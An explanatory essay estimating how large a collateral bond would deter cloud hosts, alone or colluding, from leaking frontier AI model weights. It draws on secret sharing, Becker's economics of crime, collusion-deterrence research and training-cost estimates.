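# How large a collateral bond would deter theft of frontier model weights

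## Hosts, stolen weights and the idea of a bond

A collateral bond is money or other assets that one party locks up as security for a promise and loses if it breaks the promise. Courts use bonds to bring defendants back for trial, and some blockchains use them to keep their operators honest. In principle, a bond could also protect advanced AI models from theft. A company that runs another company's model on its own machines would lock up a sum and forfeit it if investigators showed that the company had leaked the model. Whether this could work depends largely on whether the sum outweighs what a thief could earn and whether the company can raise it.

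### What a host holds

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts these numbers over months, on thousands of chips, until the model performs well. RAND (2024), a study by the American research organisation of how to protect weights, concentrates on them because they contain the result of all the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training. A rival would need all of these again to reproduce the weights, but a thief who copies them needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, since many engineers have to know it and one of them could leave with it memorised. A thief might also infer it from the weights.

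A model's weights have to be where the chips that run it are, and those chips often belong to another company. Serving a popular model takes more data centres than most developers own, so developers rent machines from cloud companies or let those companies sell access to the model directly. A host is a company whose machines store or run a model for its owner, or store one share of it. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it distributed the weights of its proprietary models to nobody outside the company except Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. That arrangement involves one host, and each additional host adds more machines and staff that could copy the weights.

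Frontier weights take up terabytes of storage, which RAND considers an advantage for defenders because an intruder who moves that much data over a network is easier to notice. Their size helps much less against a host, which owns the network and the disks.

A buyer of a stolen copy gets the model as it stood on the day of the theft, without the owner's usage rules or monitoring. Running it is cheap compared with training it. RAND estimated that running 2024 models cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). But the buyer still needs the chips and engineers who can make an unfamiliar model run well on them. The file also lacks much of what the owner knows. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, locates the know-how behind a model in source code, documents, conversations and researchers'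 heads, and notes that weights reveal only some of it. The buyer therefore lacks the means to make the next model and will not receive the owner's updates.

A stolen copy also loses value quickly, which limits the price a thief can get for it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace held, a competitor could train an equally capable model two years later with an eighth of the computing power.

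### Splitting the model among hosts

An owner who does not want to trust any single host can split the model among several so that none has all of it. The usual tool is k-of-n sharing, which divides a secret among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer than k learn nothing about it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives a method based on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

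Suppose an owner wants to split a secret, the number 42, among three hosts so that any two can rebuild it. The owner picks a random slope, say 60, and works out 42 + 60x for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 97, a prime number. Host A receives 5, host B receives 65 and host C receives 28. A and B can together find the slope by subtracting their shares, 65 − 5 = 60. They then subtract the slope from A's share to find the line's value at x = 0, which is 5 − 60 = −55, or 42 after adding 97. Host A alone knows only that the line passes through 5 at x = 1. Exactly one slope fits each possible secret from 0 to 96, and all slopes are equally likely, so A's share carries no information about the secret. To require k hosts instead of two, the owner replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine.

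An owner could cut the weights into blocks and share each block this way, but every share would then be about as large as the whole file. Encrypting the file and sharing only the short key takes less space, and sharing keys is the use Shamir mainly had in mind. Both methods protect a model in storage. To run the model, some machine has to assemble or unlock the weights, unless the hosts use slower techniques that compute on the shares directly. In Shamir's own example, a company signs its cheques with a secret key. A device accepts the cards of any three executives, rebuilds the key, signs, and then destroys the key. A machine that serves a model to customers would instead have to keep the rebuilt secret for as long as the service runs.

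The scheme fails when k hosts collude. A dishonest executive in Shamir's company needs two accomplices to forge a signature, while A needs only one in the example of the three hosts. Any two of those hosts can rebuild the weights, whether they are following the owner's instructions or have agreed to sell. The owner can require all three shares, but then the model becomes unavailable if one host goes offline. The owner can also issue new shares of the same secret from time to time, so that a share stolen last year cannot be combined with one stolen today. This stops a thief who collects shares slowly, but not a coalition, a group of at least k hosts who pool their current shares. Once a coalition has rebuilt the weights, issuing new shares does not affect its copy.

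Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, examine the same weakness in blockchains where a committee jointly holds a key that keeps pending transactions secret. Any large enough group of members can sell the ability to decrypt, and the buyer keeps profiting for as long as the key works. Sharing the key among members cannot stop such a group, so Lin and colleagues ask how large a penalty would make selling unprofitable.

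### The bond and Becker's rule

With a bond, the host locks up assets in advance, and if someone proves a breach, whoever administers the bond takes some or all of them as a penalty. Blockchain developers call this slashing. Bail is a familiar precedent. As the economist William Landes explains in *The Bail System*, American courts typically set a bond as security for a defendant's appearance at trial, and the defendant may pledge an asset or have a professional bondsman guarantee the sum. A bond has an advantage over a lawsuit because the assets are already set aside, so the host loses them even if it has spent the proceeds of a theft or gone bankrupt.

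How large must the penalty be? The standard starting point is Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of an essay that Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker set aside theories of criminal character and treated an offence as a choice: a person commits it if its expected payoff is better than that of the alternatives. Let Y be the income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, p the probability of conviction, and U the value the offender puts on a given income. Then the expected value of the offence is

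p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For an offender who cares only about the average outcome, this comes down to Y − pf. Now put the host in the offender's place. Write V for the gain from the theft and B for the bond, and let p be the chance that someone discovers the leak and traces it to the host while the bond is still locked. The theft does not pay when the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

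p × B ≥ V, or B ≥ V / p.

If the gain is $100 million and the chance of being caught is one in two, the bond has to be $200 million. If the chance is one in ten, it has to be $1 billion. A cautious host will stay honest for somewhat less than V / p, the gain divided by the chance of being caught, while a risk-seeking host needs a larger bond. Becker thought that offenders in general were risk-seeking, on the evidence that the likelihood of conviction deterred them more than the severity of the sentence. When several hosts leak the weights together, their combined gain has to be compared with their combined stake.

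Becker's argument for catching few offenders and fining them enormously applies poorly to bonds. If only the product of the chance of being caught (p) and the fine (f) matters, a government can use this approach to save on police, because a fine merely transfers money. But every honest host has to lock up the full bond before anything has happened. A lower chance of detection requires a larger bond, which costs honest hosts more, so money may be better spent on tracing leaks than on a larger bond.

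A few years later, Becker and Stigler (1974) took the step from fines to bonds in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. They considered deterring officials from accepting bribes by rewarding good work or requiring them to post bonds. Bonds can be applied to anyone whose job offers a constant temptation. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, restate the idea for employees: a worker who posts a bond of at least v / p at the start, where v is the gain from shirking and p the rate of detection, never shirks. They find that an employer generally cannot get the same result by underpaying workers at first and making it up to them later. The withheld wages act as a bond, but they take time to build up, and until they reach v / p the worker does better by shirking.

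That result matters for hosting, where an obvious alternative to a bond is to withhold part of the host's fees. Suppose deterring theft takes $200 million and the owner withholds $50 million a year. The host would have too little at stake for almost four years, even though it would have the complete weights from the first day.

Bonds of this kind are rare in ordinary employment, and Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) tried to explain why in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*. Under the simplest theory, employers should demand large bonds from their staff and barely monitor them. But American firms were spending about $12 billion a year on security, and employees still stole on a large scale. Dickens and colleagues give most weight to legal restrictions on penalty clauses in contracts and to the damage that harsh punishments do to morale. They give less weight to workers' shortage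 of cash, and they doubt that the employer's temptation to seize a bond on a false charge stops the typical firm from using bonds.

Morale probably matters little for hosts, but a bond of hundreds of millions of dollars would probably make cash a serious constraint and a false accusation very profitable. Paying the forfeited money to a third party would not remove the incentive to accuse falsely. Dickens and colleagues point out that an employer who can send a worker's bond to the Red Cross can still use the threat to extract concessions. A model's owner could demand cheaper hosting in the same way, so a workable bond needs a judge whom both sides trust.

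No AI laboratory is publicly known to require such a bond from a host. Hosting contracts are mostly confidential, so such a clause could exist without outsiders knowing, but for now the bond is best treated as a proposal.

### The thief's gain and the owner's loss

A bond meant to deter theft has to be sized by what the thief stands to gain. The owner's potential loss determines compensation, which is a separate question. Becker distinguished a penalty meant purely to deter, which has to exceed the offender's gain, from one meant to fit the crime, which equals the harm to everyone else.

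Either amount can be larger. In the first hypothetical case below, a host sells a popular model to a small reseller, who pays a modest price and then undercuts the owner. In the second, the owner is about to retire the model, but one buyer who cannot train a comparable model wants it badly. The chance of tracing the leak is one half in both cases.

| | Popular model, small reseller | Retiring model, eager buyer |
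|---|---|---|
| Thief's gain (V) | $50 million | $400 million |
| Owner's loss | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Smallest bond that deters | $100 million | $800 million |
| Bond that repays the owner if the leak is traced | $1 billion | $50 million |

In the first case, a $100 million bond is enough to deter the host from leaking the weights, though it would cover only a tenth of the damage if the host leaked them anyway. In the second, a bond that fully covers the owner's loss still leaves theft profitable, because the host would earn $400 million against an expected loss of $25 million.

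There is still a respectable argument for setting the bond by the owner's loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1994), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, favour liability based on harm because courts make mistakes. If a penalty only just matches the gain, a small underestimate of the gain makes the act profitable, and the harm may be many times the error. In the case of the popular model, an owner who puts the thief's gain at $45 million instead of $50 million will ask for a bond of $90 million. The host then expects to lose $45 million and gain $50 million, so it sells the weights, and the owner loses $1 billion. If the owner sets the bond by its own loss, its estimate can be wrong by 10 per cent, or even by half, and the host will still have no incentive to sell.

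The argument depends on the harm being much larger than the gain, as it is for the popular model but not for the retiring one. The bond for the retiring model has to be based on the thief's gain, and it may be unenforceable, because common-law courts are reluctant to uphold a contractual sum far above any plausible loss. Besides the owner's loss, theft can threaten national security, which is part of RAND's case for protecting weights, and a misused model can injure people who have no contract with either company. Counting these harms would raise the harm-based figure, perhaps by a great deal, but there is no agreed way to price them.

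### Leaks that a bond does not deter

All of this supposes a host that decides, as a company, whether to steal. Weights can escape without any such decision.

Outsiders may break into the host's machines and steal the weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, counts 38 distinct lines of attack, available to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. A bond cannot deter a host from a theft it did not commit. The owner could still slash the bond after any leak from the host's machines, whoever was to blame, which would give the host a strong reason to invest in security. But this turns the bond into a form of insurance, and an honest host would want payment for carrying the risk of a state attack that it has little hope of stopping. If the contract instead excuses break-ins,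 a dishonest host has a strong incentive to stage one and keep its bond.

Theft by a single employee is a different problem, because the employer loses the bond and the thief does not. An engineer who sells a copy for $5 million costs the employer perhaps a hundred times that amount. Dickens and colleagues note more generally that a manager's misconduct can cost a firm far more than the manager gains by it. Becker and Stigler's scheme would require the individual to post the bond, but no engineer has the money. The company's bond can still give the company a reason to vet and watch its staff. Sharing helps more directly, since an employee who can reach only one host's share needs an accomplice at another company.

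Finally, a host may act on its government's orders. Its managers must then weigh losing the bond against losing a licence or going to prison, and the price of the weights hardly affects their decision. The government may also repay whatever the host forfeits, and if the locked assets are within its jurisdiction, it may be able to prevent anyone from seizing them.

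## How large a penalty deters one leak by several hosts

The rule that a bond must be at least V / p, the gain from theft divided by the chance of getting caught, applies to one host acting alone. When an owner splits a model among several hosts, at least k of them must act together to steal it, and the weights they sell keep working long after the sale. Lin and colleagues built their model of collusion around these two features, though they mainly had decryption keys in mind.

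### A leak that keeps paying

Their main example is a blockchain committee that holds the key to pending orders and opens each batch only once the sequence of orders is fixed. Any k members could open a batch early and sell what they see to a trader, who buys just before a large order pushes the price up and sells straight afterwards. Time runs in rounds, with one batch in each. Three quantities describe a leak by a coalition S:

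- The stage value, v_r(S), is what the coalition can earn from a buyer's early access to round r alone.
- The reachability set, R_S(t), contains every round that the buyer can read if the coalition leaks in round t. It always includes round t, and the committee's handling of its keys determines how many later rounds it includes.
- The exposure, κ(S), is the loss that the coalition bears once, when it leaks. A slashed bond counts towards it, and so do legal liability and lost future fees.

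A discount factor δ, at most 1, reduces the value of each round according to how long the coalition has to wait for it. A leak in round t is then worth the sum of everything it reaches:

Λ_t(S) = sum of δ^(r − t) × v_r(S) over all rounds r in R_S(t).

The main theorem is that the penalty deters the coalition exactly when it covers the largest such sum:

κ(S) ≥ the largest Λ_t(S) over all rounds t.

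The proof is short because Lin and colleagues assume that a leak becomes public and ends the leakers' participation in the system. A coalition can therefore leak only once, and its plans can differ only in when it leaks, if at all. If coalition S leaks in round t, it gains Λ_t(S) and pays a penalty of κ(S). If the penalty is at least as large as the largest gain in any round, leaking is never profitable. If the penalty is smaller than the gain in some round, the coalition profits by behaving honestly until that round and then leaking. Becker's comparison of one gain with one expected penalty is the special case in which a leak reaches a single round.

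If each of T rounds is worth 1 and there is no discounting, a committee that uses one key throughout needs a penalty of T, because a leak in the first round opens all T rounds. With a fresh key for every round, a leak opens only one round, so a penalty of 1 is enough. A committee that uses the same key for a year of daily batches but sets the penalty at one day's value has therefore set it 365 times too small. If the key never expires, each round is worth v, and the coalition has discount factor δ, the penalty has to be v / (1 − δ), which grows without limit as the coalition becomes more patient.

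Lin and colleagues give an illustration in which a round is worth at most $50,000 and δ is 0.95:

| What the leaked key opens | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| One round | $50,000 |
| Four rounds | $185,494 |
| Every later round | $1,000,000 |

These amounts assume the fine is certain. When tracing may fail, the deterrent is the fine's expected value, as in Becker's rule, so a $500,000 fine that the committee can impose 40% of the time deters as much as a certain fine of $200,000. That is more than enough to deter a leak that lasts one round and just enough for one that lasts four, but only a fifth of what is needed to deter a permanent leak.

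Lin and colleagues took real profit figures from Ethereum, a large public blockchain, where Christof Ferreira Torres and colleagues had counted 196,691 buy-before, sell-after attacks. The median attack earned $24.07 and the largest $20,084.01. If a leaked key opens 32 blocks of transactions, the penalty has to be $770.24 when every block yields the median profit and $642,688.32 when every block yields the maximum. Using the maximum profit instead of the median raises the penalty more than 800-fold, while a key that opens 32 blocks instead of one raises it only 32-fold. Lin and colleagues treat these profits as a stress test and advise adding a margin, since a buyer could earn more than past attackers did. Estimating V for a bond on model weights poses the same problem, and there is no comparable record of past thefts to start from.

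A penalty can also be spread over time. If the coalition pays a charge for every compromised round, and the charge is at least the value of the best round, the total charge grows at least as fast as the gain and deters a leak of any length. This would be hard to apply to weights, because the owner would have to know how long the buyer had been running the model, and the charges would eventually use up a fixed bond. Weights more closely fit a case in which each round brings a new chance q of tracing the leak, and the coalition pays a single fine f when it is traced. Without discounting, the expected fine after ρ rounds is f × (1 − (1 − q)^ρ). If the chance is 10 per cent per round, the expected fine after five rounds is 41 per cent of f, provided the money is still available to collect.

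### Why new shares do not shorten the leak

For weights, a round might be a quarter of a year, and its stage value would be what the coalition can earn from one more quarter of the buyer's use. On a blockchain, fresh keys limit the damage because each round brings new orders that the old key can't open. A host, however, usually serves the same model from one month to the next. New shares don't affect a copy that has already been rebuilt, and replacing the model protects only the new one, so the reachability set extends until the stolen model is obsolete.

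A stolen copy of a model might earn a coalition $20 million in the first quarter, then $16 million, $12 million, $8 million and $4 million, and nothing after that. These figures are invented and ignore discounting. A leak on the first day is worth $60 million, and one at the start of the third quarter is worth $24 million. An owner who looked only at the first quarter would ask for a third of the penalty needed. Since the remaining value only falls, the first day is the best time to steal, and V is the full $60 million.

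A real coalition would probably prefer a lump sum to quarterly payments, but this hardly affects the calculation. Lin and colleagues point out that competing buyers will pay no more than the surplus that access creates for them, so the value of the payment stream is an upper limit on the price. That value has to include every buyer, because a file can be sold more than once. It also has to include older models if the same key protects them. Lin and colleagues make this point about secret ballots. A leaked election key opens past elections as well as future ones, so their threshold is only a minimum for data that nobody ever means to publish.

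Under the theorem, the bond can shrink as the model ages if the penalty for a leak still covers what the leak was worth on the date it happened. That value falls from $60 million at the start to $24 million by the third quarter. But investigators may need until the third quarter to discover a first-day leak, and by then a bond that had shrunk with the model's value would cover less than half of the $60 million.

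### The bond each host has to post

Suppose every host posts the same bond B, and a coalition has m members. If a successful trace takes the bonds of all of them, the expected loss is p × m × B. It has to be at least the coalition's gain, which may depend on its size:

B ≥ V(m) / (p × m), for every m from k to n.

If the penalty is certain, this is Lin and colleagues' result for equal stakes, in which each party posts the largest value of V / m among all coalitions big enough to leak. The gain from weights need not grow with the number of sellers, since three hosts would sell the same file as five. Then the smallest coalition is the hardest to deter, because it divides the gain among the fewest bonds, and the formula becomes B ≥ V / (p × k).

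For V = $60 million, with five hosts of whom any three can rebuild the weights, the bonds in millions of dollars are:

| Members of the coalition | Bond per host if the penalty is certain | Bond per host if p = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 15 | 60 |
| 5 | 12 | 48 |

Each host therefore posts $20 million if the coalition is certain to forfeit its bonds after a leak, and $80 million if the chance is one in four. At one in four, the five hosts post $400 million in total, whereas a single host holding the whole model would post $240 million. Splitting the model cuts the bond per host to a third but raises the total by two thirds, because the two hosts outside a coalition of three must also post bonds. In general, the total is n / k times what a single host would post. An owner could bring the total back to $240 million by requiring all five shares, but the service would then stop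 whenever any one host did.

A larger coalition can require a larger bond than the smallest one does. Five hosts might have enough chips between them to run the stolen model as their own business and earn $110 million, or $22 million each. If the penalty is certain, each bond then has to be $22 million instead of $20 million. Lin and colleagues also warn that a large coalition might use the shares of only k members. If tracing exposes only those members, five hosts could earn $110 million while risking three bonds, and each bond would have to be almost $37 million.

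Hosts differ in wealth, so an owner may want larger bonds from the richer ones. Lin and colleagues allow any set of bonds in which every possible coalition has enough at stake, and they find the cheapest by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a total under such constraints. This does little to reduce what the poorer hosts must post, because a very large bond from one cloud giant does not deter three smaller companies that collude without it. Whenever V is the same for every coalition, the three hosts with the smallest bonds must still have $240 million at stake between them at p = 1/4.

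Tracing may also find only one culprit. Cryptographers can trace a leaked decryption tool to a member of the group that made it, but finding one member is easier than finding all. If the coalition loses one bond instead of three when it is traced, that bond alone has to cover V / p, so each host must post $240 million. The five hosts then lock up $1.2 billion to prevent a theft worth $60 million. Arrangements among the thieves do not change this figure. If the three split the proceeds equally and each is equally likely to be the one caught, each weighs a $20 million gain against a one-in-twelve chance of losing its bond, which again gives $240 million. The required bond depends on the average number of bonds lost per leak, which is three quarters if tracing catches all three hosts (the $80 million case) and one quarter if it catches only one.

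Fees that a guilty host forfeits can replace part of the bond. In *F3B* (2022), a design for protecting pending transactions with a committee, each trustee locks collateral c and earns a reward of a × c. The design deters t trustees from colluding only if their combined gain is below (1 + a) × c × t. If the reward is 5 per cent and the penalty is certain to be imposed, the $20 million bond falls to about $19 million. Long hosting contracts with high profit margins would reduce the bond further, as long as the host loses the remaining fees when it loses the bond.

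### When nobody notices the sale

Lin and colleagues assume that everyone learns of a leak and that the leakers are out of the system from then on. That assumption is reasonable when the buyer is a trader who has to use the stolen information on a public blockchain, but a buyer of weights can run them in a private data centre and tell no one. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a buyer who advertises for the shares of a secret, pays each server that submits one, and guarantees it immunity. Nothing in such a sale alerts the owner. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues note in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (2024) that when enough holders pool their shares, the owner cannot detect it without seeing their communications.

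Secrecy lowers p, which the formula already covers, but it also leaves the thieves in place to receive shares of the next model and sell that too. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a coalition that could keep leaking after being charged once would collect the value of every later round, even with fresh keys.

The effect of repeated sales on the required bond depends on whether each sale brings a new risk. Suppose the same three hosts receive five successive models, each worth $60 million to them in total. If every sale carries its own one-in-four chance of costing all three their bonds, then bonds of $80 million each create an expected loss of $60 million per sale, which cancels the gain from the fifth sale as it does from the first. But the risk may come mostly from the arrangement itself, for instance from the chance that the buyer eventually talks. If there is a single one-in-four chance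 for the whole series, the same bonds create an expected loss of only $60 million against a gain of $300 million, and each bond would have to be $400 million. The required bond is probably between these two figures, since a coalition that has escaped notice once has learned how to do it but also has one more sale to hide.

### Paying a colluder to report the others

The sellers are the people most likely to know about a secret sale. Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag (2019), in *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems*, propose paying them to report it. Every participant leaves a deposit with an escrow service, such as a program on a blockchain. Any participant who proves that the secret was rebuilt too early receives a reward of k − 1 deposits, and all the others lose theirs. Yakira and colleagues call this "framing", although the accusation is true.

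Take three colluders who stand to share $60 million, each with one share of the secret and a deposit of $30 million. A lone informer receives two deposits, from which the payoff table of Yakira and colleagues subtracts its own, leaving $30 million. Each colluder faces these outcomes, in millions of dollars:

| | The others stay silent | Another colluder reports |
|---|---|---|
| It reports | +30 | 0 on average, as either may be first |
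| It stays silent | +20 | −30 |

Reporting is better in both columns. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by betraying the others, although all would be better off if none did. A host that foresees the betrayal will not join the coalition. In the simplest version of the game, any deposit above $20 million is enough to deter the leak, however likely the owner is to discover it unaided.

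Colluders can still try to buy each other's loyalty, and Yakira and colleagues demand a larger deposit to allow for that. In the notation used here, their condition is

V < (k − 2) × B / 2, or B > 2V / (k − 2).

If it holds, two owners can profitably collude only if each has made at least k / 2 deposits. For V = $60 million and k = 3, the bond has to exceed $120 million. That is half of the $240 million needed when a trace catches one colluder out of three, but more than the $80 million needed when it catches all three. By this condition, rewards save money for k = 3 only if p is below one in six. Rewards work better with more participants. In the lottery that Yakira and colleagues use as an example, 250 participants each deposit 10,000 to protect a value of 1 million, and collusion is unprofitable unless one owner controls 113 of them. A developer is unlikely to find 250 companies that can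 host a frontier model.

The reward for informing also has to be a different size for weights than for a lottery. If someone reveals that the winning number leaked, the organisers can cancel the draw and the thieves earn nothing. A report about stolen weights comes after the buyer has paid and received the file. The coalition could even plan to sell the weights, have one member inform on the rest, and share the reward. If the reward equals everything the others lose, the coalition pays no net penalty.

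Yakira and colleagues meet this problem in another example, where the participants keep their gain even after someone reports them, and solve it by halving the reward. If the informer among the three hosts gets its bond back plus half of what the other two forfeit, the group loses one bond in total. The bond then has to be at least $60 million, or 2V / (k − 1) in general, which is still less than $80 million. If the informer gets only its own bond back, $30 million is enough in theory, but a company may want more than that to admit to a crime and give up its hosting business. Gong, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, find a similar trade-off. In their scheme, the first to report wins a reward and everyone else pays a penalty. The penalty plus the service fee, minus the reward, has to exceed twice the value of the secret, so each extra dollar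 of reward requires an extra dollar of penalty.

### When reporting fails

Thieves can use a bond of their own to discourage informing. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) describes a shared contract into which each colluder pays a deposit, and which destroys all the deposits if anyone in the group is slashed. A member gains nothing by informing if the deposit is as large as the rewards for doing so. (The paper's main result concerns blockchains on which the colluders can block the penalty itself, a danger wherever those who face slashing also control it.) For three hosts with bonds of $60 million each, the reward for informing is $60 million, so the ring would need deposits of $60 million each, or $180 million in total. The ring would also lose those deposits if the owner discovered the leak without an informer. At p = 1/4 it would expect to lose $45 million in bonds and $45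 million in deposits, and the total of $90 million is more than the weights bring in. A ring that could identify the informer and punish only that member would avoid the loss of deposits, so it matters whether hosts can report anonymously.

*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no reporting scheme works against colluders who can impose arbitrary penalties on defectors, even if reports are anonymous and identify every colluder. It also constructs a scheme in which a small deposit withstands penalties among the colluders that are roughly k times larger. Trust between colluders is harder to break than a contract, and a handful of large hosts that deal with each other every year may well develop it. *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* (Gong, 2025) explains that when colluders never harm one another, rewards can at best limit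 the size of the group, and only for secrets that lose value as more people learn them. Model weights are partly such a secret, since a second seller brings down the price.

If one owner controls all k hosts needed for a leak, there is no informer, and Dziembowski and colleagues exclude this case because nothing can prevent it. Controlling fewer than k still makes a leak easier. Under Yakira and colleagues' payoff table, an owner of two of the three hosts needed gains nothing by reporting and $40 million by staying silent, so it has to win over only one outsider. A developer choosing hosts would have to check who owns them and whose buildings and staff they use, since two companies that rent from the same landlord may be less separate than their contracts suggest.

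The hardest problem is false accusation. Yakira and colleagues slash everyone except the informer because the rebuilt secret doesn't show which members rebuilt it. They decided against letting an informer accuse a particular participant by producing its share, since a coalition that has rebuilt the secret can work out everyone's share and incriminate the innocent. Gong and colleagues avoid this by restricting which groups can rebuild the secret. Of the 35 possible groups of three among seven hosts, one can choose seven so that any two hosts belong to exactly one group. When two members of a group confess, the third is then known. This restriction makes recovery less reliable, because the absence of certain sets of three hosts can make the secret unrecoverable, whereas ordinary three-of-seven sharing fails only when at least five are missing.

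Dziembowski and colleagues go further and protect an honest holder even if the owner and all the other holders conspire against it. Rebuilding their secret takes an enormous number of simple computations. One machine can do them quickly, but several parties that distrust each other cannot feasibly do them jointly. Some participant therefore has to do them on its own machine, which gives it proof that it can use against the others. The scheme suits a secret that nobody may open before a certain date, but hosts that serve a model have to unlock the weights every working day, so proof that they unlocked them does not establish theft.

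A stolen copy in a stranger's hands would be better evidence, but the owner has the same weights and could have leaked them itself, through a careless employee or on purpose. Gong and colleagues deter an owner from conspiring with one holder by charging the owner fees that exceed the reward. Those fees would have to be very large to outweigh a claim on $400 million of bonds. A host would be unwise to post a bond that it could lose on the evidence of the weights alone, and would want the contract to require evidence that only a real sale produces, such as a payment record or messages between the hosts and the buyer.

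## Training and development cost as a measure of value

Nobody has published a price for stolen frontier weights, so anyone sizing a bond has to estimate the gain from theft (V) indirectly. The cost of making the model is an obvious starting point, because a buyer who could train an equally good model for $1 billion has little reason to pay $2 billion for a stolen copy.

### Why replacement cost limits the price

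A buyer will pay at most what the model is worth to it, or the cost of making an equal model plus what it would lose by waiting, whichever is less. Suppose a company would gain $3 billion from having the model today. It could make its own for $1 billion, but would lose $500 million to the delay, so it will pay at most $1.5 billion for a stolen copy. If it could download a free model that brings in $2.8 billion, it will pay at most the $200 million it would gain by having the stolen copy instead.

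A buyer would pay no more for stolen weights than it would cost them to develop a comparable model themselves. That may be much less than the owner spent, because a buyer who knows which of the owner's experiments failed need not repeat them. This limit does not apply to buyers who cannot get enough chips to train a model, an exception that matters mostly for states.

Buying chips also costs far more than using them for one training run. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware behind OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the run itself used up only $40 million of hardware value and energy. The gap is now wider in absolute terms, with a one-gigawatt data centre costing $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The cost of using the chips is the right measure for most buyers, because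 they can rent chips or keep using the ones they bought, and they would need chips to run a stolen model anyway.

### What a final training run costs

The final training run is the one that produces the released model. To estimate its cost, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, work out how many hours of chip time the run took and multiply by an hourly price:

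cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Operations are the arithmetic steps in the run. Peak speed is the most steps a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, makes a convenient example. It was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10^26 operations, so that round number gives a slightly low count. Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, which applies to Nvidia's H100 chip and to the H800, a version with slower connections. They put utilisation between 15 and 35 per cent for most of training and the price between $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour. At 25 per cent and $2, the calculation runs as follows:

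- Each chip does 0.25 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 3,600, or about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour.
- The run takes 10^26 ÷ (8.9 × 10^17), or about 112 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 47 days.
- At $2 an hour, the cost is about $225 million.

The estimated training cost is $120 million with the most favourable values for chip utilisation and chip cost, and $560 million with the least favourable. When a model's operation count is known, most of the uncertainty about its training cost therefore comes from these two figures, which developers rarely disclose.

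Reinforcement learning makes the cost more uncertain. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its better attempts. Chips spend much of this stage generating answers, which they do at low utilisation. Denain and Wu put that utilisation at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. If half of the 10^26 operations had gone to reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation, the cost would rise from $225 million to about $390 million. An operation count alone can therefore understate the cost of a model that had a lot of this training.

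The most expensive known training run is slightly larger than the example. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the record cost in Epoch AI's database grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4 at $40 million, so the record would be about $400 million in 2023 dollars. This figure covers hardware wear and energy. Renting the same chips from a cloud company would cost about twice as much, judging by the models for which Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost both ways.

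In 2024, Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), and projected that the largest run would cost over $1 billion by 2027. On that trend, the most expensive run should have cost about $740 million by July 2026. The highest cost in the database has risen tenfold since GPT-4, which is equivalent to doubling every year, the bottom of their interval. At that pace it would pass $1 billion late in 2027. Either the forecast was somewhat high or the database is missing the largest runs. The database covers only some models and, judging by developers' total spending, runs costing more than $400 million have probably taken place.

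### The rest of the research bill

Before a final run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with everything three companies spent on computing for research. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

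| | Research computing in one year | Share spent on final runs | Research computing per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% (about $500 million) | $10.40 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% (about $32 million) | $4.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% (about $27 million) | $8.10 |

These shares cover all the models each company released in about a year, so the $500 million at OpenAI paid for GPT-4.5 and several others. The shares are also rough. The video model Hailuo 02 accounts for a large part of MiniMax's total, and Denain and Wu can only place its cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, but this is too low because the total still includes the research done for Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed figure excludes research on hardware that it owns.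 Final runs also make up a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

Based on evidence from GPT-3 and other early models, Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing in total as its final training run. For the three companies, the ratios range from 4 to 10. Part of the gap arises because Denain and Wu also count basic research that serves later models.

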